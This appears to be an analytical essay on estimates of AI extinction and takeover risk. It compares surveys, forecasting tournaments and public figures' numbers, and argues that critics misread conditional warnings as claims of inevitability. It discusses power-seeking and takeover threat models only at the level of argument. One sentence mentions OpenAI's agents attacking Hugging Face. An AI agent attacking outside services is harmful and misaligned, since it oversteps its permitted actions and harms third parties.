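Surveys avoid relying on one person's premises, but their results depend on the wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They put three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to different groups of respondents:

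| What the question asked about | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The median answer to the second question was twice as high as the median answer to the first, even though the second describes only one way the first could come true and so can't be more probable. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, which is the opposite of the bias that worries Harms. Adding a 100-year limit didn't change the median, though it should have removed some of the risk unless respondents expected nearly all of it within a century.

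The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A headline could accurately report either 5% or 19% from the same survey. Both figures include outcomes other than extinction, and neither is conditional on someone building superintelligence.

AI researchers may also be unfamiliar with the arguments about takeover. When Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

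The Forecasting Research Institute asked a stricter question in its 2022 tournament. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, and disempowerment didn't count. The tournament paired experts with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and encouraged them to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups.

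The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust both groups' sense of how fast AI advances, and so to suspect that their estimates of extinction risk by 2100 are too low. But it is weaker evidence of what powerful AI would do, and the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

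### Personal estimates

Public figures often give a number without saying exactly what it measures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has used "10 to 20%" for at least two outcomes. In December 2024 a BBC interviewer asked whether he had changed his estimate of a one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse, and he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." The Guardian reported this as the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years. In April 2025 he told CBS News that AI had a 10–20% chance of taking over, an outcome people might survive.

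Hinton has also said that he puts the existential risk above 50%, but gives a lower figure in public to take account of colleagues who are less worried. Both figures are reasonable to report, since the higher one reflects how the arguments look to him and the lower one also allows for the chance that he is wrong. But because the public figure already takes his colleagues' views into account, averaging it with their figures counts those views twice.

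In November 2026, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported, but he gave no number. In 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no fixed date. The new warning sounds more urgent mainly because of its deadline. If a 15% risk were spread evenly over 30 years, the risk in the first three would be only about 1.6%, so anyone who calls the three-year risk high is much more worried about the near future than that estimate implies. But "high" could mean 10% to someone thinking about a catastrophe and 70% to someone thinking about the weather. Christiano was also talking about takeover rather than extinction.

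The table restores the missing details. "None" in the condition column means the figure already accounts for the chance that people never build dangerous AI.

| Source | Outcome | Time limit | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Extinction | None given | No aggressive policy response | Above 90% |
| Soares, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 77% |
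| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | Above 10% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | The very distant future | None | 2.6% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years | None | At least 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years | None | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
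| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI | 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI | 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
| Hinton, 2024, as the Guardian reported it | Extinction | 30 years | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Hinton, 2025 | AI takeover | Not stated | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | Not stated | "High risk" |

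No row gives the chance that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods, the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The closest figures are the recalculated ones, 7.2% for Bentham's Bulldog and 90% for Soares, and both include futures in which people lose control but survive.

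## How mistaking one claim for another distorts the debate

Two people can quote the same percentage and mean different things by it. Claims made in words are just as easy to confuse, and confusing them can lead people to the wrong policy because each claim supports a different response.

| Claim | Response it supports |
|---|---|
| Extinction must follow once general AI exists | Never build general AI |
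| Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | Wait until better methods exist |
| Catastrophe follows unless people take some countermeasure | Take it, if it lowers the risk enough to justify its cost |
| Racing is what makes catastrophe likely | Coordinate to slow down together |

The claims that extinction is inevitable and that it is likely by default could both justify a ban on general AI today. But if no general AI can ever be safe, the ban should be permanent and alignment research is pointless, whereas if the danger comes from present methods, lifting the ban safely would depend on alignment research.

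Supporting the last response requires only a weaker claim. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), explains the AI companies' talk of pacing the frontier as a call to "coordinate to slow AI progress". Someone can support slowing down without believing that AI would be deadly no matter how slowly people built it.

### Dropping the if-clause

Neil Chilson reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Reason in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026). He writes that they believe AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines and these machines will inevitably kill everyone".

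The first "inevitably" conflicts with the book's main proposal. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that the situation is not hopeless because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and "its creation can still be prevented" (Ethics Unwrapped). Chilson even describes how they would prevent it, for example by forbidding anyone to own more than eight advanced AI chips without oversight. They would have little reason to propose this if they thought nobody could stop superintelligence.

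The second "inevitably" leaves out the condition about methods. An accurate version would be: "They believe superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with roughly today's methods and understanding, and that somebody may well build it that way unless governments prevent it."

Most of Chilson's objections also apply to the accurate, conditional version of the claim. Chilson argues that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, which makes every intelligent system an agent by definition. Chilson also expects markets and societies to constrain even a superintelligence, because nobody can fully predict them. Both are real challenges, but another objection, that language models can't act in the world, is hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

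The misreading matters more for Chilson's conclusion that the book offers "stasis and despair". Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that ends when people know how to build superintelligence safely. Chilson could still object that the halt would cost too much or give governments too much power while it lasted, but would then have to weigh those drawbacks against the chance that safety research succeeds.

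Ethics Unwrapped quotes the book's central sentence in full but then makes a smaller mistake. It asks whether superintelligence, if created, will "definitely end humanity", as Yudkowsky and Soares "firmly believe". This keeps the condition that superintelligence is created but drops the one about the methods used, so never building it appears to be the only way to survive. Ethics Unwrapped describes their view more accurately later on the same page, where it writes that they expect catastrophe if nobody solves alignment before superintelligence exists.

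### Refuting inevitability and stopping there

A single plausible way to survive would refute the claim that extinction is inevitable, but would barely change a 90% estimate. Amodei's January 2026 essay is a test of whether critics distinguish the two claims.

Amodei warns against "doomerism", which he defines as believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He calls the pessimists' argument about power-seeking the "intellectual basis of predictions that AI will inevitably destroy humanity", and objects that it is not definitive proof.

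MIRI's prediction is weaker than that. It would be fairer to call the argument "one basis for predictions that AI will probably destroy or disempower humanity if companies keep using present methods". Because such predictions are about what is probable, the lack of a definitive proof is not an objection to them.

Amodei argues against both inevitability and the claim that theory makes misalignment probable. But the only weaker form of pessimism he discusses is that catastrophe is plausible. He skips the position in between, that theory and experiments together make catastrophe probable with the precautions companies now take. This omission affects policy, because in January he recommended limited rules while people looked for evidence to support stronger ones. That is reasonable if catastrophe is merely plausible, but much less so if it is probable.

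The word "doomer", which Harms calls a slur, makes this mistake easier. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, use it for people concerned about the existential risk from AI, which would include Amodei himself. Pinker warns in the subtitle of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that "doomerism may be counterproductive", although Alexander thinks humanity is more likely to survive than not. If one word covers all these people, an argument against the most extreme of them can seem to refute the rest.

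### From "no guarantee" to "certain failure"

Koçak and colleagues summarize an argument that Yampolskiy made on a podcast. In their words, the problem of controlling superintelligence is "effectively unsolvable in the long run", like building a perpetual motion machine, and "it is impossible to guarantee permanent safety". They treat these as one conclusion, but the first claim is much stronger than the second.

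Yampolskiy compares permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require extremely complex software to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has ever managed. This supports the claim that AI can't be guaranteed safe forever, but not the claim that it will cause human extinction. Software with bugs often works well for years, and many bugs are harmless, whereas a perpetual motion machine never works at all. Yampolskiy also argues that humanity would get no second chance, which makes failure worse but doesn't make the first failure more likely.

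The premises support the claim that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay safe forever, and that anyone who builds one therefore takes a risk of unknown size.

Safety research could not help if failure were certain, but it might make the risk much smaller if safety merely can't be guaranteed. People would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they might still decide that the remaining risk is too high to ever build superintelligence.

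### Hearing a warning as a prophecy

In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 at more than 10%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) calls this estimate a "prophecy" and asks why anyone would still pay into a pension. But a 10% chance that everyone dies leaves a 90% chance of needing the money, so it should lower a pension's expected value by only about a tenth.

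The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in the article, says that predictions about AI are "all over the place because we are clueless". The article contrasts a 30.5% estimate with the superforecasters' 0.38%, but part of the gap arises because the first figure is for the death of most of humanity by 2200 and the second is for extinction by 2100.

Pinker (2026) treats a scenario similarly in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with an ending of "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander helped write. In this ending, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors. Pinker calls this a "forecast of an AI doomsday". He mentions that it is the "race" ending, but not that the scenario has another, in which developers slow down and people survive. He also says that the authors' most likely year was 2027, six weeks away when he wrote, but the passage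 he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

He could have written: "In one ending of 'AI 2027', developers race ahead and an AI kills everyone in 2030. Alexander has put the overall chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three."

People who mistake a default claim for a claim that extinction is inevitable may wonder why anyone who believes it campaigns. Bentham's Bulldog complains that "you get the wrong strategic picture if you think we're all going to die", because a ban then seems the only thing worth trying. That wording leaves out a condition in MIRI's view, which is that we're all going to die if nobody stops AI development until better methods exist.

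Harms's phrase "conditional doom, but also conditional hope" answers this complaint. MIRI hopes that a global ban would give alignment research time to catch up. That hope is consistent with its conditional prediction of doom, just as a doctor can tell a patient that an infection will be fatal without treatment and then prescribe antibiotics.

Bentham's Bulldog still has a point about priorities. Someone who thinks that nothing short of a halt has much chance of working will put less effort into other measures, and Harms accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares may consider some current safety work wasteful, insufficient or dangerous. But this follows from their doubts about particular countermeasures, not from a belief that everyone will die whatever people do.

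Some critics reply to a warning with a flat denial. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* responds to the idea that AI *could* destroy humanity, which the article's summary describes as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". To refute that idea, a critic would have to show that AI can't destroy humanity, and the motives of AI companies don't show that. Alexander also disputes the claim about motives, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more.

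### Slogans stronger than the argument

People who warn about AI also cause some of this confusion, because they often change the strength of their claim from one sentence to the next. The opening of MIRI's *The Problem* contains four versions of the claim.

| Wording | Stated condition | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| "the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe" | Somebody develops smarter-than-human AI this decade | Certain |
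| "the expected outcome is human extinction" | Researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods | Expected |
| "likely to cause human extinction" | None, since it describes what companies are building now | Probable |
| "Catastrophe can be averted" | Governments respond aggressively enough | Avoidable |

One person could consistently believe all four statements, but quoting only the first would give readers a certainty, and quoting only the third an unconditional probability. The statements also describe different outcomes, since a catastrophe need not cause extinction. MIRI could avoid this confusion by using one sentence throughout, such as "If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, we think it will very probably kill everyone, but governments can still prevent that."

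*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* defines the "extinction doctrine" in three ways, which differ in whether and where they use the word "likely". In the abstract, humanity "will likely lose control" of superintelligence, which leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment. In a summary a few pages later, superintelligent AI "will escape human control", with no "likely". In the next description, humanity is certain to lose control, and extinction or disempowerment is the likely result.

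Suppose "likely" means 80%, and any step without the word is certain. The chance of extinction or disempowerment is then 80% in the first and third versions and 100% in the second. But the first and third support different policies. In the first, people have a 20% chance of staying in control, so work on control could help. In the third, they are certain to lose control, and any hope depends on how an AI would treat them afterward.

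The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same problem, because readers can't tell what conditions apply to "it" without opening the book. Titles have to be short, but "If anyone builds it with today's methods, everyone dies" is only three words longer and would make clear that Yudkowsky and Soares are asking people to wait.

### How much of the disagreement is confusion

If people mostly argued past each other, clearer wording would settle much of the debate. Koçak and colleagues offer some evidence on whether they do, having used language models to analyze what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and five types of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causes and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

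The study then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, about 9,200 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82% of the pairs. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers use it |
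|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

That leaves only about 4% for definitions. Optimists and pessimists on this podcast seem to disagree mainly about how AI works and what will happen. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure, and better wording won't settle those questions.

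But the method could miss confusion about strength, because none of the five types records whether a speaker means "must", "probably" or "could". LeCun concludes that the risks are overstated and manageable. That conflicts with the claim that control is unsolvable, but it is compatible with the claim that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Yampolskiy's conclusion combines both claims, so whether the two men count as contradicting each other depends on which claim the models compare with LeCun's conclusion. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole study also rest on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer, and those premises could easily include the condition "unless people do something".

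### Whether warnings of doom make people give up

Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling". That would be true only if people who hold the belief did less to prevent a catastrophe and their inaction made one more likely. Amodei gives no evidence for either step, so his statement is best treated as a hypothesis. If he means that warnings about AI are dangerous, those warnings would also have to cause the belief.

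Experiments on AI warnings have mostly measured concern, which the warnings do seem to increase. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as an existential threat, and a control group read none. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people each read one of several stories about AI risks, and every story increased concern. Warnings seem to affect AI experts less. When Field gave experts articles on AI safety for *Why do Experts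 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, their concern rose only slightly, and the change could have been due to chance.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after Soares himself spoke about the book at Harvard. They asked about a default claim: how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

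This is the opposite of what you would expect if the talk had made people give up. But agreeing that something should be a priority takes no effort, and the respondents had chosen to attend. There was no control group, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

More concern doesn't necessarily lead to more action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have failed to produce sustained public campaigns. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see little connection between extinction scenarios and their own lives. These reasons would explain why people lose interest, rather than why they despair.

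Research on other threats comes closer to testing Amodei's hypothesis, and its results are mixed:

- **Climate change:** In *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction*, people who read that the problem was intractable were less willing to act than people who read neutral information. This is the clearest support for the hypothesis, though the researchers call it preliminary.
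- **The environment:** In *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, doom-and-gloom arguments didn't make people put more effort into an environmental task, and slightly reduced participation when the researchers pooled all their data.
- **COVID-19:** In *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a fatalistic message had no effect on support for measures against the disease, while an optimistic one raised it a little. People who felt more fatalistic were much less willing to support such measures, but that doesn't show which caused which.

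People's beliefs about what will cause a disaster may matter more than whether they expect one. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,409 American adults, who each answered questions about one type of global risk, such as pandemics or technologies like AI. People who thought the end of the world was near were more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget, while those who thought a divine force would end the world were less willing. These are only correlations, but they suggest that people give up when they think the outcome is beyond human control. If so, saying "everyone will die unless governments act" should do less harm than saying "everyone will die".

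A separate belief, that nobody can stop AI development, has already shaped political debate. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), industry witnesses at US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 often suggested this. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He may have been right about the politics, but senators help decide whether a pause happens. If enough lawmakers reject one because they expect others to, the prediction comes true even if most of them would otherwise have supported a pause.

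A direct test of Amodei's hypothesis would randomly assign people to read a claim that AI will kill everyone, a claim that it will unless governments act, or an unrelated text. Researchers would ask the readers whether they thought extinction was avoidable, and record what they did about the issue over the following months, such as writing to a legislator or giving money. None of the AI experiments described here made that comparison.
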